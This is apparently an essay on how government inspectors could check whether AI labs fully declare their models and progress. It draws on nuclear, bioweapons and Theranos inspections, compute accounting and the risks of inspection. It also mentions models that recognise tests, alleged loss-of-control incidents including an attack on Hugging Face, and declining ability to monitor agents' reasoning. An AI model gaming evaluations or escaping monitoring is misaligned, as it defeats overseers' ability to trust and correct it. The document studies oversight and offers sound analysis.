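Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check the declarations. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. Richard Hooper, who managed a major reform of the inspections in the 1990s, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that the older system could reliably check correctness but could do little to check completeness.

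Checking that a lab's declaration is complete is harder than checking that it is accurate, because the inspector has to rule out everywhere an undeclared model might be. Suppose a lab declares that Model A is its best model and scores 70% on some test. The inspector can run the test and check the score in an afternoon. To check that there is no better Model B, she has to search for one. If Model B is on one of the lab's 40 storage systems and she searches ten at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it. If the lab chooses which ten she searches, she has almost no chance.

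Hooper thought inspectors needed a lot of cooperation from a country to check well whether its declaration was complete. South Africa helped them through a long, difficult process that eventually succeeded. North Korea helped at first, but less and less as problems came to light, and in 2003 the agency still couldn't say whether North Korea's first declaration had been complete. The inspections still had some value, because the agency knew that its own data contradicted North Korea's account.

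The International Atomic Energy Agency now has stronger powers in most countries, but checking that a country has declared all its nuclear material is still harder than checking the material it has declared. In 2024, 137 countries had accepted both full inspections and an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

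### The search for a German bomb

Much like the official, the Alsos Mission had to find out how close somebody else was to a technology that nobody had yet built. The United States set it up in 1943, while its own scientists were working on an atomic bomb. The mission's soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies across Europe, looking for the German bomb project. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific work, described the mission in his 1947 memoir, *Alsos*.

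In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Germany's leading nuclear physicists. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The papers were good evidence partly because the physicists had written them for one another, without knowing that Goudsmit would read them.

One professor's files might not have covered the whole project, so the mission kept looking. In April 1945 it found the Germans' experimental reactor at Haigerloch, which had never sustained a chain reaction. The scientists had buried uranium in a field and sunk research papers in a cesspool, but revealed the hiding places under questioning. The mission also tracked down a large stock of uranium ore that Germany had taken from Belgium. A second, secret bomb project would have needed uranium, so finding the ore made it less likely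 that such a project existed.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and let inspectors check its declared nuclear material. Jacques Baute, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency's Iraq office, wrote in *Timeline IRAQ* (2004) that Iraq then ran a secret weapons programme for a decade without the inspectors detecting it. He wrote that much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that Iraq had declared. The inspectors could visit the site for years and still miss the programme because they had no authority to look in those buildings.

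After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to see any site, document or person in Iraq. Iraq still tried to hide as much as it could. The inspector David Kay recalled in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* that Iraq declared in April that it had no prohibited nuclear material, then eight days later admitted only to what it had reported before the war and a peaceful research programme. According to an IAEA report on the second inspection, that summer, Iraqi officials refused access to two sites and removed material after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. The inspectors photographed the material, and the pictures strengthened their suspicion that it came from undeclared uranium work.

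Iraq usually admitted to an activity only after inspectors had exposed it, and it denied all work on weapons until the seventh inspection, in October 1991, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Unannounced visits, laboratory analysis of dust wiped from surfaces, and intelligence from other governments helped the inspectors. In 1995 the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes fled the country. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over large quantities of documents and let inspectors question all the relevant staff. Until then, Baute wrote, it had tended to offer one spokesperson for each technical subject.

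By the end of 1998, inspectors could say how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear bomb. According to a summary published by the Acronym Institute, Iraq had made major progress on the weapon itself but still faced significant hurdles. The inspectors had needed about seven years to learn this, with legal powers that AI inspectors are unlikely to get.

In March 2003, days before the American invasion, the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Baute was judging his own office's work when he praised this assessment, but the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found nothing to contradict it. Inspectors can therefore sometimes correctly conclude that there is nothing to find. It helped that these inspectors had databases of Iraq's sites, equipment and personnel from the 1990s, so they knew what to look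 for and whom to ask.

### The Soviet biological sites

British intelligence suspected throughout the 1980s that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons, despite having agreed not to. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a huge secret programme. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. One of them, Christopher Davis of Britain's defence intelligence staff, later described the trip in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*.

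The hosts knew the visitors were coming and had cleaned everything. They filled much of the time with long speeches, allowed no video, and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. At one site Davis asked for light in a dark steel chamber, and his hosts told him the bulb or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed him a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed it and wouldn't let go for several minutes.

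Davis managed to see heavy dents on the inside of the chamber's steel door, and he took them as evidence of explosive tests with germs. His hosts said workmen had made the dents with a hammer when the door didn't fit. When Davis asked about smallpox at another site, the tour stopped for about an hour, and he assumed his hosts were phoning their superiors for instructions.

The visitors had strong suspicions both before and after the visit, but they got no admission. Davis's account is one participant's memory of events several years earlier, but internal documents support his claim of a deliberate cover-up. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that Soviet officials decided to continue the concealment even after Pasechnik had defected.

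A team that knew nothing of Pasechnik might have accepted the story about the hammer. Davis estimated that the network had about 50 establishments, so even a perfect inspection of the four sites would have missed most of the programme. Honest interviews wouldn't have revealed everything, because even managers in the civilian part of the programme weren't cleared to know about the most important decisions.

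### The vice president's tour of Theranos

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Vice President Joe Biden toured its premises in July 2015 and called what he saw the laboratory of the future. The journalist John Carreyrou reported in his book *Bad Blood* that the company had cleared out and repainted a room for the visit and filled it with its own devices. Theranos ran most of its tests in its real laboratory, on ordinary machines from other manufacturers.

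An earlier official inspection had also missed the problem. According to Carreyrou, a state inspector came in 2013 and saw the part of the laboratory with the ordinary machines. The company's own devices were downstairs, and managers told staff not to go in or out while she was there. She found only minor faults. Her findings may have been correct, but they didn't cover the devices downstairs.

In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former Theranos employee, complained to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors examined the Theranos laboratory's procedures and records that autumn and found serious faults, one of which put patients in immediate danger. Theranos later withdrew two years of results from its devices, and a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

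The same AI lab can have reasons to exaggerate its progress and to play it down, so an inspector has to look for hidden failures, as at Theranos, and hidden capabilities, as in Iraq and the Soviet Union.

### What made some visits informative

| Visit | Who decided what the visitors saw | What they knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsos, 1944–45 | The visitors | How a bomb project has to work | A correct verdict |
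| Iraq before 1991 | Iraq, through its declarations | Little except the declarations | A missed weapons programme |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Mostly the visitors, after much resistance | Intelligence from other governments | An accurate picture, after about seven years |
| Soviet sites, 1991 | Mostly the hosts | A defector's account | Strong suspicion |
| Biden at Theranos | The company | Mainly the company's claims | A false impression |
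| Federal inspectors at Theranos | Mostly the visitors | A former employee's complaint | Serious faults found |

In these cases, visitors learned most when they chose where to look and had information that didn't come from the host. Either one helped on its own. Davis's team, for example, had little control over its tour but knew from Pasechnik what a steel chamber might be for.

Repeated visits were not enough in Iraq, where inspectors failed to find the nuclear weapons programme before 1991. Expertise alone wouldn't have been enough at Theranos either. A blood-testing expert in Biden's place might have asked harder questions but would still have been shown a room that the company had prepared.

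These six episodes are famous because the inspections went dramatically right or wrong. People forget routine inspections that honest hosts pass, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often hosts deceive. They show only what deception looks like and what has exposed it.

### How far a visit should change the official's mind

Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is close to general intelligence, under whatever definition her government has chosen. She then gets some evidence that the lab is close. If *a* is the probability of getting such evidence from a lab that is close, and *b* is the probability of getting it from a lab that isn't, her new estimate should be

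0.30*a* / (0.30*a* + 0.70*b*)

Suppose the evidence is an impressive demonstration. A lab that is close could almost certainly give one, so *a* is 95%. But a lab that isn't close could probably find something impressive to show too, so *b* is 70%. Her estimate should rise from 30% to only about 37%.

Now suppose the evidence is that a team of experts working inside the lab has concluded that the lab is close to general intelligence. If they would reach this conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it isn't, her estimate should rise to about 63%.

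These probabilities are made up for illustration. The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is about 1.4 for the demonstration and 4 for the resident team. A more spectacular demonstration would help her only if a lab that isn't close to general intelligence would find it harder to stage.

She also has to know what to think if the team finds that the lab is not close, and this is where completeness matters most. Suppose a lab that is close can keep its best model away from the team half the time that the team would otherwise have recognised it. The team would then detect closeness only 40% of the time:

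| Evidence | Probability if close | Probability if not close | Estimate if the evidence appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive demonstration | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| Resident team finds that the lab is close | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| The same, when the lab can hide its best model | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |

A negative finding should reassure the minister a good deal if the lab can't hide anything, because it cuts the estimate from 30% to 10%. If the lab can hide its best model, the same finding cuts the estimate only to 24%, even if the team was just as careful.

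A failed demonstration would be very informative, as the 7% in the first row shows, but an official who asked for demonstrations would rarely see one fail. A lab that expected to fail would cancel or show something easier.

She could also mistakenly count similar evidence several times. If she treated three impressive demonstrations as independent, she would raise her estimate to about 52%. But if the lab chose all three, the second and third would add little, because a lab that can select one flattering task can usually select two more.

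### Where AI labs differ from these cases

Goudsmit could recognise an unfinished bomb project because physicists knew roughly what a finished one required. The Germans needed a working reactor or a way to enrich uranium, and they had neither. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for general intelligence. An inspector who found that a lab had no solution for long-term memory might conclude that the lab was years from general intelligence, when a single good idea would be enough.

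AI research also leaves less physical evidence than nuclear work. Uranium dust can stay on a wall for years, but a model is a file, and staff can copy or move it without leaving any residue. Some AI research also needs so few chips that a frontier lab could easily hide them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide to develop about half of the new methods in two well-known models.

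A large training run is much harder to hide than a new method. Scher, who like Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale, so researchers need larger, more conspicuous experiments to learn which ones matter. An inspector therefore has a fair chance of finding a secret giant model but would probably miss a secret method for improving the next one.

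Secrets are also much harder to keep in a company than they were in Iraq or the Soviet Union. AI researchers change jobs, talk to friends at rival labs and post on social media. An engineer who leaves OpenAI may have several job offers, and risks far less than a defector from the Soviet programme did. This makes it hard for a lab to hide a major breakthrough for ten years. Hiding it for six months is probably much easier, and that is a long time at the current rate of progress.

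For the same reason, an AI inspector can't take as long as the inspectors in Iraq did. War, sanctions and demolition had ended the Iraqi programme by the time they understood it. An AI lab would release several new models while the inspector was still working out how it kept records.

The nuclear cases also involved a crime or a broken treaty, but a frontier lab that doesn't disclose a model may be doing nothing wrong. It might see no reason to mention an unfinished project. An inspector who assumes bad faith could mistake ordinary disorganization for concealment, and staff who feel like suspects tend to say less.

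### How a lab can shape the findings

The lab can influence the result at several points before the minister reads the inspector's memo, including by choosing what the inspector sees. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its new outside assessors will investigate, and has set different terms for each of them. Some difference is reasonable, because Goodfire, which studies the inside of models, needs different material from Apollo, which studies deception. But a company that divides the work this way can leave gaps between the assignments that no assessor is responsible for examining.

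The lab may also decide how much of a finding to pass on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI judges what is relevant, and its choices might do no harm for years, but a reader of the system card can't tell whether they have.

Redaction can remove the most useful part of a report even when everyone acts in good faith. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Zvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. The records that reveal most about how close a lab is to general intelligence are often its most valuable trade secrets. A lab that discovered how to give models lasting memory, for example, would have a good commercial reason to redact the discovery, and readers of the report would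 then underestimate how close the lab was to general intelligence.

Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm any staff statements that Apollo can't verify itself, which could also skew what Apollo publishes. Suppose staff tell an evaluator ten things, five of which suit the company's public position and five of which don't. If the company confirms all of the first five and one of the others, five of the six published statements will support the company, though all six may be true. Apollo's right to report refusals is a valuable protection, because a reader who knows that four statements are missing will trust the other six less.

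There is a reasonable case for such a rule in public reports, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every casual remark. In a confidential memo, the inspector could include unconfirmed statements, labeled as such, along with the company's reply.

Incident reports can be incomplete in the same way. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. This is an allegation, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as an incident. If the state is right, someone could have confirmed every incident OpenAI had announced and still missed most of them.

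### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can tell an inspector what the records leave out if they feel safe doing so. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak freely, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

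Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company neither told him what he had said wrong nor put the reason in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believes he was really fired for months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

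Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

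OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account the next day. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, that they forgive mistakes made in good faith, and that many of their researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

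Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the researchers disclosed or to whom. Companies usually have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, while dismissed employees usually have an incentive to present themselves well. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since the three might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced more gently against people who caused it less trouble.

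Whichever account is true, the dispute matters for inspection because it gives OpenAI staff good reason to say as little as possible to the next outsider. They now know that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, which the company had invited in, and that he says he never learned what he did wrong. If OpenAI is right, it could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators, but so far it has mostly told them that the rules were already clear.

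A government could make it illegal for a lab to punish an employee for truthfully answering an official inspector's questions, whatever her contract says. The protection wouldn't need to cover what she tells journalists or private evaluators, so the lab could still protect its secrets from everyone else.

### Records that the lab has to keep

An inspector can't examine records that don't exist. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), a professional AI auditor, describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions, such as ones about the academic calendar, but had begun opening students' personal files. The engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but made no official record because no rule required one. August asks all her clients for records of such near misses, and most have none. She thinks audits should cover test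 environments as well as released products.

A frontier lab keeps far more data than a university, but it may delete or scatter that data. Scher suggests requiring labs to keep auditable records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and to hand over any that inspectors request. To judge how close a lab is to general intelligence, an inspector would also want a dated register of every large model and its test scores. Including abandoned models would help the inspector spot a lab that showed only its successes.

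Records are easier for a company to accept than a resident inspector, but Scher considers them weaker evidence. A dishonest lab could leave a model off the register, but it would then also have to fake computing logs, code history and meeting notes that agreed with one another. The inspectors in Iraq made progress partly because they learned how Iraqi organisations documented their work and could tell which reports were missing.

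### Unannounced visits and private interviews

Short-notice inspections worked in Iraq because moving heavy equipment takes time. They would work less well on files, since a lab could hide a folder in seconds. An unannounced inspector should therefore ask for information that is hard to alter quickly, such as a list of every job running on the main cluster at that moment, or the names of the models that ten randomly chosen researchers used that morning.

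A right to make surprise visits is also useful only if the government is willing to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in any member country, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no country has ever asked for one. The right hasn't exposed any cheating, though it may still deter some.

The inspector should choose whom to interview, speak to them without managers present, and ask several people the same question separately. She should include people from different parts of the company, because a lab may restrict its most sensitive projects to a small group, as the Soviet programme did. An engineer outside that group may sincerely say that the lab has no stronger model when it does.

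Scher also proposes having at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that their organisation is not doing prohibited research. To help inspectors judge how close a lab is to general intelligence, the statement could say, "I know of no model in this company that is more capable than those on the attached list." This would cost little, and the threat of prosecution would make many people hesitate to sign a false statement. Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary, which might ask only employees who didn't know about the concealed work.

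Whistleblowers could reveal some of what a lab leaves out. The US securities regulator gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This would be awkward to copy for AI labs, because a lab close to general intelligence may not have broken any law, and so may owe no penalty. A government could instead reward people who expose false declarations.

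### Accounting for the chips

Compute accounting is the closest AI equivalent to tracking uranium. A lab keeps a record of how its chips are used, and inspectors check the record and then work out whether enough computing time is unexplained to allow a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how governments might do this under a treaty, though many of their ideas would also work within one country.

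Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the lab can account for 95% of those hours, 10.8 million are left. If training a rival to its best model would take 30 million chip-hours, the lab can't have trained one secretly on those chips during that period. But an experiment that used eight chips for the whole 90 days would take only 17,280 chip-hours, or 0.008% of the total, and nobody would notice it. Compute accounting could therefore help rule out a secretly trained giant model, but it couldn't rule out a new idea that the lab had tested in a small experiment and kept secret.

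The lab could also disguise a secret run as something else, such as serving customers. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of jobs from the register to see whether they get the declared results. If 5% of the chip-hours had false labels, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. The inspectors would need a computer that both sides trusted with the lab's code, and Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order. The lab might also have rented chips elsewhere, so the inspectors would have to check its cloud contracts.

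Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart describe were years from being ready when they wrote, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. An inspector who can walk into a data centre and count the chips doesn't need chips that report their own location.

### Gains that the declared work can't explain

Inspectors can also test a lab's models regularly and check whether the work the lab has declared could plausibly explain any improvement. Scher proposes this for countries that have agreed to stop improving AI, where any gain would be suspicious. Models at an ordinary lab are supposed to improve, so an inspector would look for a jump much larger than the declared computing power and methods could produce.

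An inspector couldn't prove much from an unexpected jump in a model's test scores. Researchers can't reliably predict how much a given change in training will improve a model, so the jump could surprise an honest lab too. Models that recognise tests make the scores less reliable. Scher concludes that such results can only show where to investigate further. The method also fails if the lab never gives the inspector its best model.

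The labs' own releases would provide a simpler check. Suppose a lab tells an inspector in March that one model is its best, then in April releases a much better one that had finished training in February. The inspector could then prove that the March declaration was incomplete. By comparing old declarations with later releases, she would gradually learn which labs to believe. This check would not cover models that a lab never releases.

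### Saying how much assurance a verdict carries

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of labs' safety and security practices. The levels range from limited, one-off assessments to continuous checking that is meant to remain reliable even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. They describe how much confidence an audit can justify, so a lab with poor safety practices could in principle be audited at the highest level.

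A similar label would help the minister. The memo could use the same sentence to report that a lab isn't close to general intelligence whether the finding came from a week of tests on models the lab selected or from a year of unrestricted access. The inspector should say which it was, list what she asked for and didn't get, and describe the largest thing the lab could have hidden without her noticing.

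## The costs and dangers of government inspection

A year of unrestricted access would produce a more reliable memo than a week of tests. It would also let more outsiders see a lab's secrets and give the government more information to misuse. The argument's fifth premise is that the better judgement is worth these risks.

Inspection looks cheap if only money is counted. In an earlier example, a $5 billion measure would prevent a $10 billion loss if AGI arrived within three years. A minister who puts the chance of that at 30% shouldn't pay for the measure. Suppose an inspection would move his estimate to either 60% or 15%. If his 30% is a fair average of the two, he has a one-in-three chance of ending up at 60%. At 60%, he would spend $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $6 billion, for an expected gain of $1 billion. Before he knows the result, a one-in-three chance of that gain makes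 the inspection worth about $330 million.

Even a large team of inspectors would cost a small fraction of that sum. So if inspection isn't worth it, it must be because the inspectors would judge badly, leak something, or give the government a finding it would use badly.

### Officials who may not understand what they see

The people best able to judge a frontier lab are those who could work there, and the labs pay far more than a government can. An official without their experience might read notes on a failed experiment and not realise that the failure had ruled out the lab's main plan. She might mistake an ordinary result for a breakthrough because a confident researcher called it one.

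Critics can point to leadership turnover at the American testing centre, now called CAISSI. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

Britain has invested much more in this work than the United States. The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute and its parent department's annual report, DSIT (2026). Most of the American figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

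| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | $11 million, with $27 million requested for 2027 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Some of the 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work, with 34 more requested |
| Testing | More than 30 models | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 |

The testing figures don't show which body does better work, because an assessment can take a few days or several months. The American request isn't law, and sources differ slightly on its size. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $28 million. One stated purpose of the request is "assessing the state of AI progress" at home and abroad, which is closer to the official's question than most of the centre's work.

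NIST budgeted $169,279 a year for each of the best-paid scientists it wanted to hire. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at customer prices. At that rate, the agents would cost $600,000 over 250 working days, about three and a half times the scientist's salary.

A small budget can also bias the verdict. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber skills and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The same is probably true of research skills. The agents described earlier that tried to write scientific papers had $3,000 per attempt. At that rate, testing one model from one lab with ten attempts at each of 30 projects would cost $900,000, or about 8% of the American centre's present budget. An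 agency that can't afford this will tend to judge labs to be further from general intelligence than they are.

Britain's record is the best reply to the objection. Its institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many of the recruits took a pay cut, according to Mint. The amount of work is also limited, because there are only about five frontier labs, as Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in her notes on OpenAI's policy blueprint. She thinks the government might assess the labs sooner and more independently by doing it itself than by building up a private industry to do it.

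Congress could also give the American centre more money and a firmer legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Khan reads another draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year. She adds that special hiring powers would let the centre recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap.

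The objection is therefore a good reason not to send the American centre as it is now, but a weak argument against inspection in general. Skill has its limits, though, since METR's researchers were experts with unusually good access and still couldn't say precisely how much faster Anthropic was moving.

### More people who know the secrets

A lab's most valuable secret may be a training method that an engineer could explain in a short conversation. An inspector who understands the method well enough to judge the lab's progress can also pass it on. If she inspects every lab, she will know things about each that its rivals would pay for, and foreign spies will want her files. Governments have lost sensitive files before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records from background checks on more than 21 million people.

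In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with planting a recording device in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The Justice Department said the device was behind a television, plugged into a USB port and hidden in toilet paper, Asianet Newsable reported. According to the complaint, people used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force cited the unproven charge as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but he didn't say a foreign state was involved.

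If the allegation is true, somebody thought OpenAI's conversations were worth committing a serious crime for, which supports the objection. But the accused worked for OpenAI. A frontier lab already trusts many people, so a few inspectors might add little to the risk.

Suppose that 2,000 of a lab's employees know something worth stealing, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and that a leak would cost $20 billion. The lab then has about an 18% chance of a leak each year. Ten equally trustworthy inspectors would add less than 0.1 percentage points, an expected cost of about $16 million. If each inspector were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, because inspectors know more and attract more spies, the ten would add 0.8 points, or about $160 million. At twenty times the risk, the expected cost would be about $320 million, nearly all of what the inspection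 was worth to the minister in the earlier example. All these numbers are invented, but the inspectors' own security probably matters far more than their salaries.

Simple rules would reduce the risk of leaking a lab's secrets. Inspectors could read records on the lab's own machines, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in the summer, and never take a copy of a model. They could write in their memo that a lab has a promising approach to long-term memory without explaining how it works. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

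Inspectors could also check the lab's security. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels for AI models. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The labs may have improved since. If they haven't, an inspector who got them to fix their security might prevent more leaks than she caused.

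The American drug industry made a similar objection in the 1990s, when countries were negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, opposed routine visits because a look at the equipment or a sample of a microbe might give away a valuable product. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft agreement. It said the inspections would put confidential business information at risk and doubted that they would catch cheats.

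Yet the same companies regularly let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into their factories to examine production records in detail, because they can't sell drugs without its approval. The FDA also answers to their own government, while the convention's inspectors might have come from countries with competing firms. An American inspector at OpenAI would be in a position more like the FDA's, but OpenAI would have a better argument for keeping out a British inspector, who would be more like the visitors the drug companies feared.

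### A finding that the government could misuse

A government that learns how close a lab is to AGI can use the knowledge for purposes other than preparing the country. It might threaten a company that had criticised the president, or help a friendly one catch up. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how much harm officials can already do at short notice.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access for Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its restrictions). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it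 disabled both models worldwide within hours. After private negotiations, the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

The five senators who signed the letter called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but asked it to publish its standards, name the officials responsible and explain how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, called the responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "haphazard".

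All five senators are Democrats, and the classified evidence may have been stronger than the public account. But if one jailbreak was enough to justify shutting down two models, a secret assessment that a lab was close to general intelligence could probably justify much more.

The usual remedy is to separate the people who inspect from the people who decide. That is difficult in the United States. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the president could fire the head of any new AI regulator. A Supreme Court decision in June, *Trump v. Slaughter*, left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House.

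The testing centre has already moved closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* describes critics' fears that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Trump has called fears about AI's risks a hoax, according to Mint, so an official might hesitate to tell him that a lab was close to general intelligence.

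An inspector could report to Congress instead. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. It would need new legal powers to enter a private lab. The law could also give the lab the right to attach a reply to the memo, and it could require any official who changes a finding to leave the original wording in place. These rules would make it harder to distort a memo, but they wouldn't stop a government from reading an accurate one and deciding to seize the lab.

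Keeping inspectors out wouldn't remove that danger either. The Commerce Department issued its June order without having anyone stationed inside Anthropic.

### Inspectors who depend on the industry

Inspectors can end up serving the companies they inspect. An official who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient with it. Khan thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable, because almost nobody outside the labs has the necessary experience. She wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before people move between government and the labs. The field is small enough that Paul Christiano has had roles at both the American centre and the OpenAI Foundation.

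Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre isn't independent of the industry even now. She notes that it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" within government.

Private evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest, because they need the lab to invite them back. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they have to be careful for this reason, and that she asked what they were avoiding saying.

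Anthropic chose Accenture for its evaluation programme, but the two companies also have a partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to large businesses. About 30,000 Accenture staff are to be trained on Claude. A firm that makes money when its clients adopt Claude has a reason to avoid findings that would frighten them. It could also have a reason to overstate how close Claude is to general intelligence, because that might help to sell the product.

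Accounting had a similar problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably disqualify Accenture from assessing Anthropic.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September calling for standards of independence. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each lab to give several groups the same access as its own safety staff. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay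 evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed (Jefferson Public Radio).

METR's independence has been questioned too. Hatheway praises its work but notes that it depends on labs for early access and computing credits, and David Sacks dismissed the idea that it was independent. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies, but it still needs access. Its public criticism of Anthropic's survey methods and August risk report is better evidence of independence. However, OpenAI had to approve METR's June post, so readers can't be sure what METR would have included otherwise.

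Much of this objection favours official inspectors over private ones, because an inspector with a public salary and a legal right of entry doesn't need a fee or an invitation. Mint makes this case for the British institute, which has no commercial conflicts. But the institute's access is voluntary, so a lab that disliked its findings could in principle stop inviting it too.

### What the verdict itself might cause

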